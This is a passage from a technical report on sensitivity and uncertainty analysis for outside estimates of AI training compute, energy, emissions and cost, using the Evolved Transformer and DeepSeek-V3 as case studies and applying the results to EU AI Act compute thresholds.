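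Ranking groups of inputs has the same drawback but needs no new formula. The analyst puts correlated inputs into one group, makes sure the groups are independent, and calculates an index for each. When compute is known, utilization and power together account for 91% of the variance and PUE for 9%. When compute is unknown, it accounts for 93%, utilization and power for 7%, and PUE for less than 1%. Iooss and Prieur consider groups unsatisfactory because an analyst may still need indices for individual inputs. Group indices may be enough, though, for someone deciding whether to research compute or the hardware's efficiency.

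Sampling from a joint distribution keeps the original inputs. In a Monte Carlo simulation, this takes two independent draws from a standard normal distribution, z₁ and z₂:

ln(utilization) = ln(0.40) + 0.246 × z₁

ln(power) = ln(0.97) + 0.136 × (0.7 × z₁ + 0.714 × z₂)

The shared z₁ produces the correlation, and the factor 0.714, or √(1 − 0.7²), keeps the range for power at its original width. Sampling the inputs this way is enough for an uncertainty analysis, provided the analyst can justify the joint distribution.

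Calculating sensitivity indices takes more work. The usual method swaps one column between two tables of draws, which breaks the correlation and can combine high utilization with low power. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give an extreme case in which two inputs can be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 0) but never (1, 1). If the first input is 1, the second cannot change. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* notes that the most widely used estimators of Sobol indices cannot process dependent data, although several researchers have since found ways to calculate the indices directly from a set of inputs and outputs.

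One method, which Kucherenko and colleagues published in 2012, estimates first-order and total-effect indices by fixing some inputs and drawing the others from their conditional distributions given the fixed values. It allows correlations of any form, but the analyst must know these conditional distributions and be able to sample from them. This is easy for lognormal inputs but much harder for data without a known distribution.

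In the same year, Mara and Tarantola proposed transforming the inputs into independent ones before the analysis. In the example, this means replacing power with the part of it that utilization doesn't predict. Their method separates an input's full effect, including the part due to its correlation with other inputs, from the effect that remains after removing the correlation. For power, the full effect is the 4% in the table and the remaining effect is the 26%. An analyst then has to explain two figures for each input, and neither is its share of the total.

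### Shapley effects

Shapley effects provide a single share for each input by averaging over all the orders in which the inputs could become known:

Shapley effect of input i = average over all orders of [ V(i and the inputs before it) − V(the inputs before it) ] / Var(Y)

Here V is the variance explained by a set of inputs, Var(E[Y | those inputs]). In the example run, power contributes 4% if it becomes known before utilization and 26% if it becomes known after. Each case covers half of the possible orders, so power's Shapley effect is the average, 15%. PUE's position in the order makes no difference because PUE is independent of the other two inputs.

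Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in game theory in 1953 as a way of dividing what a team earns among its members. Art Owen applied it to the variance of a model's output in 2014, for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it for dependent inputs in 2016 and introduced the name "Shapley effects". The effects are never negative and add up to 100%, whatever the correlations. Owen and Prieur also show that describing an input by its logarithm instead of its value does not change the effects. Taking the logarithm of the output does change them, as it does with Sobol indices.

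For a linear model with two correlated inputs, Iooss and Prieur give a formula that requires no simulation. Applied to utilization in the example run, with σ for the standard deviation of each logarithm, it becomes:

Shapley effect = [ σ_U² − ρσ_Uσ_P + ½ρ²(σ_P² − σ_U²) ] / Var(Y)

An input's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total-effect indices in such a model, but not in every model. Iooss and Prieur constructed an example with both an interaction and correlated inputs in which one input's Shapley effect exceeds both indices.

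Because it is an average, a share of 15% doesn't show a regulator that knowing power is nearly useless on its own but useful once utilization is known. *Coupled unbiased MCMC for estimating Shapley effects under dependent inputs* (Hirono and Goda, 2026) explains that Shapley effects also don't separate interactions in the model from correlations among its inputs.

The calculation can also require a lot of computation, though this isn't a problem for the energy formula. An exact calculation needs the variance explained by every possible set of inputs. There are 7 sets for three inputs, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Song, Nelson and Staum reduced the work by randomly sampling orders of the inputs. Even so, Iooss and Prieur used 730,000 model runs for a standard test function with three inputs, and they recommend replacing slow models with an emulator.

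### Credit for an input outside the formula

A more serious objection is that an input can have a positive Shapley effect even if the model doesn't use it. Iooss and Prieur show this with an output that equals the first of two inputs. If the inputs have a correlation of ρ, the second gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2, which is about 25% at a correlation of 0.7 and 50% at a perfect correlation. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues call this "Shapley's joke" in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022).

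In an analysis of AI training, an input that doesn't affect the energy estimate could easily get a nonzero Shapley effect because it is correlated with one that does. Suppose compute is known, utilization and power are independent, and larger clusters tend to have lower utilization because their chips spend more time exchanging data. The number of chips doesn't appear in the energy formula, but if an analyst included it as an input, with a correlation of −0.7 with utilization, it would get a Shapley effect of 18%. Power, which does affect the energy, would have 22%.

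Whether the number of chips should get credit for its correlation with utilization depends on the purpose of the ranking. Owen and Prieur argue that two inputs that completely determine each other should count equally, since the output is a function of either one alone. The credit is reasonable if the ranking is for an outsider looking for information, because knowing the number of chips would help predict utilization. But it would mislead an engineer who wants to reduce energy use, because changing the number of chips saves energy only if it changes utilization.

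Redundant inputs also reduce the shares of variance attributed to other inputs. Cho and Joseph note that if p inputs are perfectly correlated, each gets a Shapley effect of 1/p, even if only two of them appear in the formula. An analyst could therefore make utilization look less important by adding several proxies for it.

Herin and colleagues proposed proportional marginal effects as a remedy. Like Shapley effects, these average over orders of the inputs and add up to 100%, but they give some orders more weight than others so that an input the model doesn't use gets zero. Cho and Joseph compared the two measures for two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, one with a coefficient of 0.001 and the other with a coefficient of 1. The input with the smaller coefficient had a Shapley effect of 20% and a proportional marginal effect of 0.00005%.

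For the example run with known compute and a correlation of 0.7, the proportional marginal effects are 70% for utilization, 21% for power and 9% for PUE. The Shapley effects are 76%, 15% and 9%, which give the same ranking. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends using the two measures together, because their agreement strengthens confidence in a ranking. An input with a large Shapley effect but almost no proportional marginal effect is probably a proxy for another input.

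### When the correlation is unknown

An outsider will seldom have enough data to measure a correlation such as the 0.7 between utilization and power. The practical answer is to repeat the analysis at several values and report only the rankings that hold at all of them. For the example run with known compute, the results are:

| Correlation | Factor for energy | Shapley effect of utilization | Shapley effect of power | Shapley effect of PUE | First-order index of power |
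|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 79% | 14% | 7% | 0.3% |
| 0.7 | 1.36 | 76% | 15% | 9% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 61% | 24% | 15% | 33% |

Utilization ranks first at every correlation in the table, so the estimator can report that ranking without knowing the true correlation. Power ranks second by its Shapley effect, but its first-order index is lower than PUE's at correlations of 0.5 and 0.7, so the estimator should not claim that power is the second most useful input to learn.

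The most extreme correlations between utilization and power limit the uncertainty in energy. If compute is known, the factor for energy lies between 1.23, at a correlation of 1, and 1.89, at a correlation of minus 1. If compute is unknown, the factor lies between 3.1 and 3.6, and compute accounts for at least 75% of the variance at any correlation.

A weak correlation with the most uncertain input can matter more than a strong one between two minor inputs. If larger runs tended to have lower utilization, with a correlation of minus 0.3 between compute and utilization, the factor for energy would rise from 3.3 to 3.7. A correlation of plus 0.3 would lower it to 2.9. Both changes are larger than the effect of the 0.7 correlation between utilization and power, so an estimator who doesn't know the compute should test the correlation between compute and utilization first.

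Four inputs have six pairwise correlations, which must be compatible with one another. For example, if utilization had a correlation of 0.9 with both power and PUE, the correlation between power and PUE could not be below 0.62. Varying each correlation separately can produce impossible combinations, so the estimator should check all six together before running a simulation.

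## When inputs are unknown or the model is wrong

Every ranking of the example run's inputs, with or without correlation, divides up the variance that a formula produces from the estimator's ranges. The shares add up to 100% even if the formula is wrong. An input that the formula omits, or that the estimator holds at a single value, has a sensitivity index of zero because it never varies. On the logarithmic scale, the true value is:

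ln(true value) = ln f(true inputs) + ln M

In this equation, f is the estimator's formula, and M is the factor by which it would miss the true value even if every input were correct. Most analyses implicitly assume that M is 1. If M is 2 or one twentieth, varying the inputs will not reveal the error, because M is not an input.

Three different problems can make an estimate worse than its interval suggests:

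| Problem | Effect on the ranking | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The range for a known input is too narrow | The input ranks too low, and the total interval is too narrow | Better evidence for the range |
| The developer has not disclosed an input | The input's rank depends on a guess, or the input is missing | Disclosure, or limits on its possible values |
| The equation is wrong, or it counts the wrong things | None, so the ranking looks normal | Tests on known runs, rival equations, an audit of the assumptions |

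The example run's range for utilization, 27% to 60%, may be too narrow. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports OpenAI's figure of 24.6 TFLOP/s for the average throughput of the V100 chips that trained GPT-3. The chips' peak was 125 TFLOP/s, so utilization was about 20%. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and large runs have probably become more efficient since. But widening the range to a factor of 2 to include 20% would raise utilization's share of the variance in energy from 12% to 28%, and the factor for the total from 3.3 to 3.7.

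xAI did not disclose the chip-hours used to train Grok 4, so Epoch AI extrapolated them from what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up the training. Epoch AI gives ranges for the rental price and the electricity price but not for chip-hours, so a sensitivity ranking based on the published ranges would put one of the two prices first.

### An architecture search with an 88-fold overestimate

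The best-documented failure of an outside estimate concerns the neural architecture search Google used to develop the Evolved Transformer, a translation model. In such a search, a computer trains thousands of candidate models to find a better design. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that Google's search emitted 284 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

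The calculation had four steps:

1. Google had reported that the search took 979 million training steps.
2. An earlier model, the large version of the Transformer, had taken 84 hours to complete 300,000 steps on eight NVIDIA P100 chips. At that speed, the search would take 274,120 hours on eight chips.
3. The eight chips and their server drew an estimated 1,515 watts. With a PUE of 1.58, the average for data centers in 2018, this gives 656 MWh.
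4. Average emissions from electricity in the United States were 0.43 kg per kWh, which gives 284 tonnes.

Patterson and colleagues, who included the people who had run the search, put the actual emissions at 3.2 tonnes. To save time and money, the search had used a smaller version of the Transformer and processed an eighth as many examples in each step. Google had also run it on its own second-generation TPU chips in an efficient data center.

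| Correction | Reduces the estimate by a factor of | Share of the error on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2.3 | 19% |
| Fewer examples per step | 8 | 46% |
| TPUs instead of P100s | 3.3 | 27% |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Local instead of average electricity | 1.0 | 0% |
| Total | 88 | 100% |

A factor of 18.7 comes from the smaller model and fewer examples, which Strubell and colleagues missed because they misread how the search worked. The rest of the difference is harder to call a mistake. They had no figures for Google's hardware, so they described a search on ordinary chips in an average data center. The corrected estimate for that scenario is 15 tonnes. The 3.2-tonne figure relies on Google's own records of 200 chips running for 6.8 days and its measurement of 208 watts per chip.

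An ordinary uncertainty analysis would not have exposed the misreading. Suppose the estimators had given power an uncertainty factor of 1.5, PUE 1.4 and the carbon intensity of electricity 2. Their 90% interval would have run from about 120 to 680 tonnes, which excludes both 3.2 and 15 tonnes. A sensitivity analysis would have attributed 63% of the variance to carbon intensity, 22% to power and 15% to PUE. On that basis, they would have researched carbon intensity, the only input that was almost exactly right.

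Moving PUE or power to an extreme value would not have corrected the estimate either. With a PUE of 1.0, the physical minimum, the estimate would still have been 180 tonnes. For power alone to lower it to 3.2 tonnes, each P100 and its share of the server would have had to draw about 2 watts instead of 189. Better evidence on power would have made the estimate worse, because Patterson and colleagues measured an average of 271 watts for P100s with their share of the server, which would have raised it from 284 tonnes to 407.

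Comparing two estimates of the same quantity could have revealed the problem. Strubell and colleagues also calculated that the search would take 32,623 hours on a single TPU. Their P100 figure amounts to 2.2 million chip-hours, or 67 P100-hours for every TPU-hour. The TPU's peak speed is only 2.4 times that of the P100, so at least one of the figures had to be wrong. Their cloud cost estimates also differed widely, at $0.9–3.2 million for P100s and $44,000–147,000 for the TPU. The TPU's power draw was not public, so they could not convert the TPU hours into emissions and used the P100 figure, which contained the error.

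*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) found that some papers also mistook the 284 tonnes for the emissions from training the Evolved Transformer once. The number was an estimate for the search that produced the model's design, which happens once, after which developers can train the design many times. Training the medium-sized version took 120 TPU-hours, cost $40 and emitted 2.4 kg, about 120,000 times less than those papers assumed.

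### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

The second mistake about the Evolved Transformer was a boundary error, which means treating a figure as if it covered more or less than it does. A better-known example involves DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Many people took the published figure of about $5.6 million to be the full cost of developing the model.

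DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the training cost at $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, preparing the model for longer texts took 119,000, and the later stages of training took 5,000. The report states that the estimate covers "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The Interconnects newsletter article *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* therefore blames the misreading of this figure on the general reaction to the release, not on DeepSeek.

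Uncertainty about the rental price affects the estimate less than the choice of which costs to include. At $1.50 to $3.00 per hour, the cost would be $4.2 million to $8.4 million. Including experiments could raise the total to between $25 million and $58 million, if final runs made up the same share of DeepSeek's compute spending (about 10% to 23%) as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied for Epoch AI.

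Other published figures for DeepSeek cover different costs. The company put the cost of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this is in addition to about $6 million for the base model. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate.

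| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Turning the base model into DeepSeek-R1 | $0.3 million |
| Official training of DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 with experiments, using other companies' shares | $25–58 million |
| Buying all of DeepSeek's servers | $1,600 million |

The SemiAnalysis estimate is unverified. It also covers chips that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and uses for trading and for running finished models. It therefore cannot be used as the cost of DeepSeek-V3, just as $5.6 million cannot be used as the company's research budget. Combining the four rows into one wide range would mix estimates of four different quantities.

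### Testing estimates on disclosed runs

The most direct way to find a wrong equation is to apply it to a training run whose true figure is known. In 2021, Patterson and colleagues tested two online emissions calculators this way, using models for which they knew the chips, training time and location. One calculator gave 0.53 to 1.64 times the emissions they had worked out from measurements, and the other gave 0.91 to 2.42 times. Generic tools can therefore come within a factor of about 2.5 when the user knows how the model was trained, which Strubell and colleagues did not.

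DeepSeek-V3 offers a similar test for chip-hours. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section gives 3.3e24 FLOP. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so an outsider could have calculated the pre-training time in several ways:

| Assumption | Estimated chip-hours | Compared with the reported 2.66 million |
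|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, 40% of 16-bit peak | 2.3 million | 13% too low |
| Active parameters, 40% of 8-bit peak | 1.2 million | 57% too low |
| All parameters, 40% of 16-bit peak | 42 million | 16 times too high |

Counting all parameters is a mistake for a mixture-of-experts model. The choice of peak speed is less obvious because DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training. With the 8-bit peak and a factor of 1.5 for utilization, the range would end at 1.7 million chip-hours, below the reported figure. The 16-bit peak works better here, but choosing it after seeing the reported figure doesn't test the method. It might work less well for the next model if that model does more of its arithmetic in 8-bit format.

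*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) has the same weakness. It applies a more detailed formula to DeepSeek-V3 after the disclosure and gets 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below the reported total. Part of that agreement may be luck, since the calculation assumes that most of the training used texts of 32,000 tokens. But DeepSeek says 96% of the chip-hours went into pre-training, before it extended the model to that length. The estimated cost of $2.9 million is about half the reported $5.6 million, because the calculation implies a price of $1.16 per chip-hour instead of $2.

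Cottier and colleagues checked their cost estimates against the costs of two models. The developers of OPT-175B had recorded 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 per hour, or $1.98 million. For BLOOM-176B, only the cost of the whole project, about $3 million, was available. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so Cottier and colleagues inferred that it cost $1.2 million.

| Model | Known or inferred cost | Cloud estimate | Amortized estimate |
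|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | $1.2 million | $2.0 million (66% too high) | $0.8–0.9 million (25–33% too low) |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million (25% too low) | $0.7 million (65% too low) |

The amortized method did better for BLOOM and the cloud method for OPT, so the comparison does not show that either is better overall. The BLOOM result is also weak evidence because the "known" cost is an estimate. BLOOM's Hugging Face page gives the cost of the whole project as the equivalent of $2–5 million in cloud computing. Taking 37% of that for the final run gives $0.7–1.9 million, a range that includes the amortized estimate and ends just below the cloud estimate.

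Two cases can validate very little. For GPUs, the published 90% interval for amortized cost runs from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, and both models fall inside it. But even a method whose intervals contained the true cost only half the time would succeed in both cases in a quarter of such tests. At the 95% confidence level, two successes rule out only success rates below about 22%. Confirming a rate of at least 90% would take 29 successes in a row.

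The test was also easier than most real cases, because the developers had disclosed the computing resources they used. Without the usual factor of 3 for chip-hours, the ranges that Cottier and colleagues gave for chip price, server costs and depreciation combine to a factor of about 2.2. The cost of OPT-175B was 2.8 times the amortized estimate, which is outside this narrower range. One possible reason is that the chip price range is too narrow. Another is that the $2,500 hourly rate was a rental price, which covers more than the depreciation and electricity in the amortized estimate.

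Wang and colleagues had far more cases to check against in *Hugging Carbon*, but only from developers who published their emissions. As of October 2026, no developer of a closed frontier model appears to have published chip-hours or costs that would test an earlier outside estimate, so the methods remain untested on the models outsiders know least about. There also seem to be no public compute estimates for closed frontier models released in 2026.

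More disclosure would help, and Patterson and colleagues recommended that researchers publish their own energy use and emissions. *Primer* (2021), which describes a later architecture search at Google, followed this advice and reported 2.06 tonnes. This figure was also an estimate, calculated by taking the earlier search's 3.2 tonnes and adjusting for chip-days, PUE and carbon intensity. It assumed that the chips drew the same power in both searches, which is plausible because both used second-generation TPUs. The researchers also knew how their own search was set up, so they could not repeat the earlier mistake about the set-up.

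### Treating rival equations as an input

When an estimator knows of two plausible equations, a simulation can include both. Each round first draws which equation to use and then draws the other inputs. The choice of equation works like a switch and gets a sensitivity index like any other input. If one equation gives R times the result of the other and has a probability of p, the switch adds this variance on the logarithmic scale:

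variance from the switch = p × (1 − p) × (ln R)²

For the architecture search, the rival assumptions were full-size models and a smaller set-up, and R was 18.7. With the ranges for power, PUE and carbon intensity from the earlier calculation, and a 50% probability for each assumption, the switch would account for 88% of the variance. Even if the smaller set-up had only a 5% probability, the switch would account for 59%, more than the other three inputs together. Either result would have given the estimators a reason to recheck the description of the search.

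The same technique also works for the choice between 16-bit and 8-bit peak speed. If both were equally likely for the example run and utilization were 40% with either, the choice would account for 19% of the variance in energy. It would rank second, behind training compute at 69% and ahead of utilization at 9%.

The index for a switch depends on the probabilities assigned to the equations, which are usually judgements. Averaging over the equations can also produce a misleading central value. The geometric mean of 284 and 15 tonnes is 66 tonnes, but neither account of the search supports that figure. It is clearer to report the result for each equation separately and use the index only to decide whether the choice of equation needs research. The method's main limitation is that it covers only equations someone has thought of, so an analyst who was sure that the search had trained full-size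 models would not have added the switch.

### Auditing the assumptions

Finding equations and boundaries that nobody has questioned requires a different kind of review. Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, who criticised one-at-a-time analysis, also proposed a checklist called sensitivity auditing. It covers the whole process of producing an estimate, including why the estimate is needed. An auditor looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether the modellers have overstated or understated the uncertainty, and asks whether the calculation answers the right question. The modellers should also publish enough detail for others to repeat the work.

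For the architecture search, the most useful step would have been to record that the figure of 84 hours for 300,000 steps came from the large Transformer with full-size batches. The auditor could then have looked for evidence that the search used the same settings. Google's paper contained the correct settings, but Patterson and colleagues concede that the necessary details were scattered over several subsections.

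An audit should examine the correction as critically as the original estimate. Most of the people who produced the 3.2-tonne figure worked at Google, which had an interest in a low number. Their detailed breakdown makes the factor of 18.7 easy to check, but readers have to trust the company's power measurement. Like the original estimate, the figure leaves out emissions from manufacturing the chips and building the data center. That boundary is reasonable, but a reader who wants the total climate impact needs to know about it.

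Auditing produces a list of doubts rather than a number, and the list depends on what the auditor knows. Someone unfamiliar with architecture searches might not think to ask whether the search used smaller stand-in models. An auditor also cannot show that the list is complete.

### Reporting bounds

Choosing a probability distribution requires judging which values within a range are more likely. Without evidence for that judgement, an estimator can report only the lowest and highest values that the available evidence allows.

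Suppose an outsider knows that the example run used 16,384 H100s for between 60 and 120 days, but does not know its training compute. For the upper bound, the servers draw their full rated power, 1.275 kW per chip, and PUE is 1.25. For the lower bound, they draw 0.575 kW per chip, the lowest average in the training jobs that Newkirk and colleagues measured, and PUE is 1.0. The run's energy use is then between 14 and 75 GWh.

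Turning these bounds into probabilities requires a further assumption, because the bounds alone do not imply that 40 GWh is more likely than 70. The chance of more than 60 GWh would be about 25% if every value between the bounds were equally likely, but 13% if the logarithm of the energy were evenly distributed. The facts about the run give no reason to prefer either assumption.

Even crude bounds can reveal a serious error. For the architecture search, Strubell and colleagues had a figure of 32,623 TPU-hours but no power draw. If they had assumed 1 kW per chip, more than five times their own figure for a P100, and a PUE of 2, they would have calculated 65 MWh, or 28 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. This upper bound is only a tenth of their published estimate, so they could have seen that something was wrong without knowing the TPU's actual power.

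Bounds still depend on the model. If the developer used a second cluster that the outsider did not know about, the true energy use could exceed 75 GWh. A wrong system boundary can therefore invalidate an upper limit as well as a 90% interval.

A more practical objection is that bounds reflecting the full uncertainty may be too wide to support a decision. When even the hardware is secret, the range for compute can be enormous. Epoch AI's "Speculative" label already spans a factor of nearly 1,000, and that is only a 90% interval. Such a wide range is of little use to a grid planner who has to approve or reject a connection.

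Whether bounds are too wide, however, depends on the question. Bounds of 14 to 75 GWh rule out the possibility that the example run used 100 GWh. They do not settle whether it used more than 60 GWh, but they show which facts would. If the outsider learned that the run lasted no more than 90 days, the upper bound would fall to 56 GWh, which is below 60 GWh.

If the planner cannot wait for that information, they have to use probabilities, but they can repeat the calculation with several plausible distributions. If the right decision is the same whether the chance of exceeding 60 GWh is 13% or 25%, the choice of distribution does not matter. Otherwise, the decision depends on a judgement that the available evidence does not support, which the planner would have missed by using only one distribution.

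## Using the analysis in compute and cost thresholds

Some laws impose duties above a set amount of training compute or spending, so a regulator has to decide whether a particular run exceeds that threshold. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will cross it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

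The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not the duties for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains.

### From a range to a probability

If the range for compute is lognormal, the chance that a run exceeded a threshold is:

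chance = Φ( ln(best estimate / threshold) / sigma )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and sigma is again ln(k) / 1.645. For a best estimate of 7e24 FLOP with a factor-of-3 range, ln(0.7) is −0.36 and sigma is 0.67. Dividing gives −0.53, and Φ(−0.53) is about 30%. The chances of exceeding 1e25 FLOP for other estimates are:

| Best estimate | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 31 |
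|---|---|---|---|
| 3e24 FLOP | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 7e24 FLOP | 30% | 40% | 43% |
| 3e25 FLOP | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| 5e25 FLOP (example run) | 99% | 87% | 78% |

A wider uncertainty range moves every model's probability of exceeding the threshold towards 50%. If the evidence were as poor as it is for GPT-4, a model with a best estimate of 3e24 FLOP would have more than a one-in-four chance of being above the threshold, but a regulator who looked only at the best estimate would treat it as safely below.

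The probability at which a regulator should act depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing a model above the compute threshold is four times as harmful as questioning a provider needlessly, the regulator should ask questions whenever the model has more than a 20% chance of being above it. With a factor-of-3 range, the chance reaches 20% at a best estimate of about 5.7e24 FLOP, well below the legal threshold.

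The lognormal distribution may fit badly near a threshold because developers know the threshold, and some may plan runs that end just below it. An outsider's estimate based on this smooth distribution would then overstate the chance that those runs crossed the threshold.

### What the Commission counts

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two formulas for compute and specifies which computation to include. For a model that may exceed 1e25 FLOP, the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to its capabilities. For smaller models, the count includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

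If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, it must count the compute that generated the data, including any data it discarded. When it generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. If it merges several models, it must include the compute that produced their parameters. It can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and safety tests
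- training a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory

These rules can determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9e24 FLOP. Suppose another model, with 400 billion active parameters, generated 4 trillion tokens of synthetic text for it, and the developer kept 1 trillion of them. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so generating all the synthetic text took 3.2e24 FLOP.

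| Treatment of the synthetic text | Total |
|---|---|
| Publicly accessible, so none of it counts | 9.0e24 FLOP |
| Private, but the developer wrongly counts only the text it kept | 9.8e24 FLOP |
| Private, and the developer counts all of it | 1.22e25 FLOP |

Only the last total is above 1e25 FLOP. An outsider who knew the exact number of parameters and tokens could still misjudge whether a model is above the threshold, because developers seldom reveal how much text they discarded.

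### The 30% margin

Providers may use any method, as long as they judge the result to be "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, so the true value must lie between 0.7 and 1.3 times that figure. If a provider reports 8e24 FLOP, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6e24 to 1.04e25 FLOP. For any reported figure between 7.7e24 and 1.43e25 FLOP, the true value could be on either side of the 1e25 FLOP threshold.

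Because the margin is a percentage of the reported value rather than the true value, it allows larger overestimates than underestimates. A provider can report up to 43% more than the true value but at most 23% less. The Commission allows a margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends, but it still expects them to document their assumptions, method and uncertainties.

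The margin is a standard of accuracy and does not raise the legal threshold to 1.3e25 FLOP. It also has no stated probability, unlike the 90% intervals used so far. If it were a 90% interval of roughly a factor of 1.3 either way, a provider's estimate of 7e24 FLOP would leave about a 1% chance that the true compute was above the threshold, compared with 30% for the outsider's estimate. At 9e24 FLOP, the provider's chance would still be 25%, and the annex has no rule for this situation.

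Even a provider with full records could use up much of the margin by counting the wrong operations. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating the entire forward pass raises the work from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. If the provider reports a total from hardware logs that include the repeated work, 25% of the reported figure is excess.

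### Comparing and checking declared figures

Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. A gap of that size can exceed the Commission's margin of error. If a provider reports the lower estimate and the higher one is right, the error is 40% of the reported figure.

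They propose requiring both estimates and using the geometric mean. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the geometric mean is within a factor of 1.18 of each, so the error would be below 20% whichever estimate was right. But averaging doesn't help if both estimates share an error, and the gap is often larger than 1.4. One standard deviation above the average, the gap is about 2.1, and the geometric mean would be off by 31% or 44% of the reported figure, depending on which estimate was right.

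Erben and colleagues would also let providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute. They consider this precise enough because thresholds differ by orders of magnitude. That argument works for most models, but not for one near a threshold. Leaving out a fifth of the compute makes the reported figure too low by 25% of its value, which again is most of the error the Commission allows. If models with different number formats share the same chips, they suggest assuming the peak speed of the smallest format. This could double the estimate, an error of 50% of the reported figure. These proposals are advice to the Commission and not part of its guidelines.

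For verification, they recommend that providers report the length of the run, the number and type of chips, the expected utilization and basic facts about the architecture. A regulator could then repeat both calculations and investigate if the results differ widely. Matching results would be weaker evidence, since a dishonest provider could invent figures that agree.

Cloud companies could confirm chip-hours without seeing the model, although Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to such records. Logs for individual chips would be unwieldy because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so Erben and colleagues suggest using totals and averages instead. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, though a good result could mean the developer trained the model efficiently.

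None of these checks would find a run that the provider never declared. To find such runs, Erben and colleagues propose a register of large clusters, identity checks on cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers.

### Energy under the AI Act

The AI Act has no energy threshold for models, but providers must give their documentation of energy use and computational resources to the Commission's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk, the legal category that uses the 1e25 FLOP threshold.

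Since the duty covers known or estimated consumption, a provider without suitable meter readings can presumably calculate the figure from chip-hours, power and PUE. In the example run, a provider that knew its chip-hours could estimate its consumption to within a factor of about 1.3. The 30% margin in the guidelines applies only to compute. To compare energy figures from different providers, a regulator will therefore need to know whether each figure was metered or calculated, and whether it includes cooling.

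### When the definition of cost decides

Laws that set a threshold in dollars have to define the cost of training. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 1e26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. GPT-4 shows how much the definition matters for the second condition:

| Measure of cost | Estimate for GPT-4 | Uncertainty factor | Chance of exceeding $100 million |
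|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | $40 million | 3.7 | 12% |
| Cloud rental | about $80 million | 3 | 37% |
| Purchase of the hardware | $800 million | 2 | nearly 100% |

The first and last estimates are from Cottier and colleagues. The rental figure uses their average two-to-one ratio of cloud to amortized cost, which may not be exact for GPT-4. Its uncertainty factor covers only the chip-hours. The purchase-price estimate is 20 times the amortized-cost estimate, a far larger factor than the measurement uncertainty in either figure. A better estimate of chip-hours could not determine which measure a law should use.

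SB 1047 based its cost threshold on average cloud prices at the start of training, but that average still has to be estimated. The example run, which costs $70 million at $2 per chip-hour, would reach $100 million at about $2.85.

A cost threshold also corresponds to more compute as computing gets cheaper. A run of 1e26 FLOP on the example's H100s would take 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 per hour. If prices fell at the rate that Cottier and colleagues assumed for hardware, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about a year. SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both thresholds, so the cost threshold would have exempted a growing number of runs above 1e26 FLOP.

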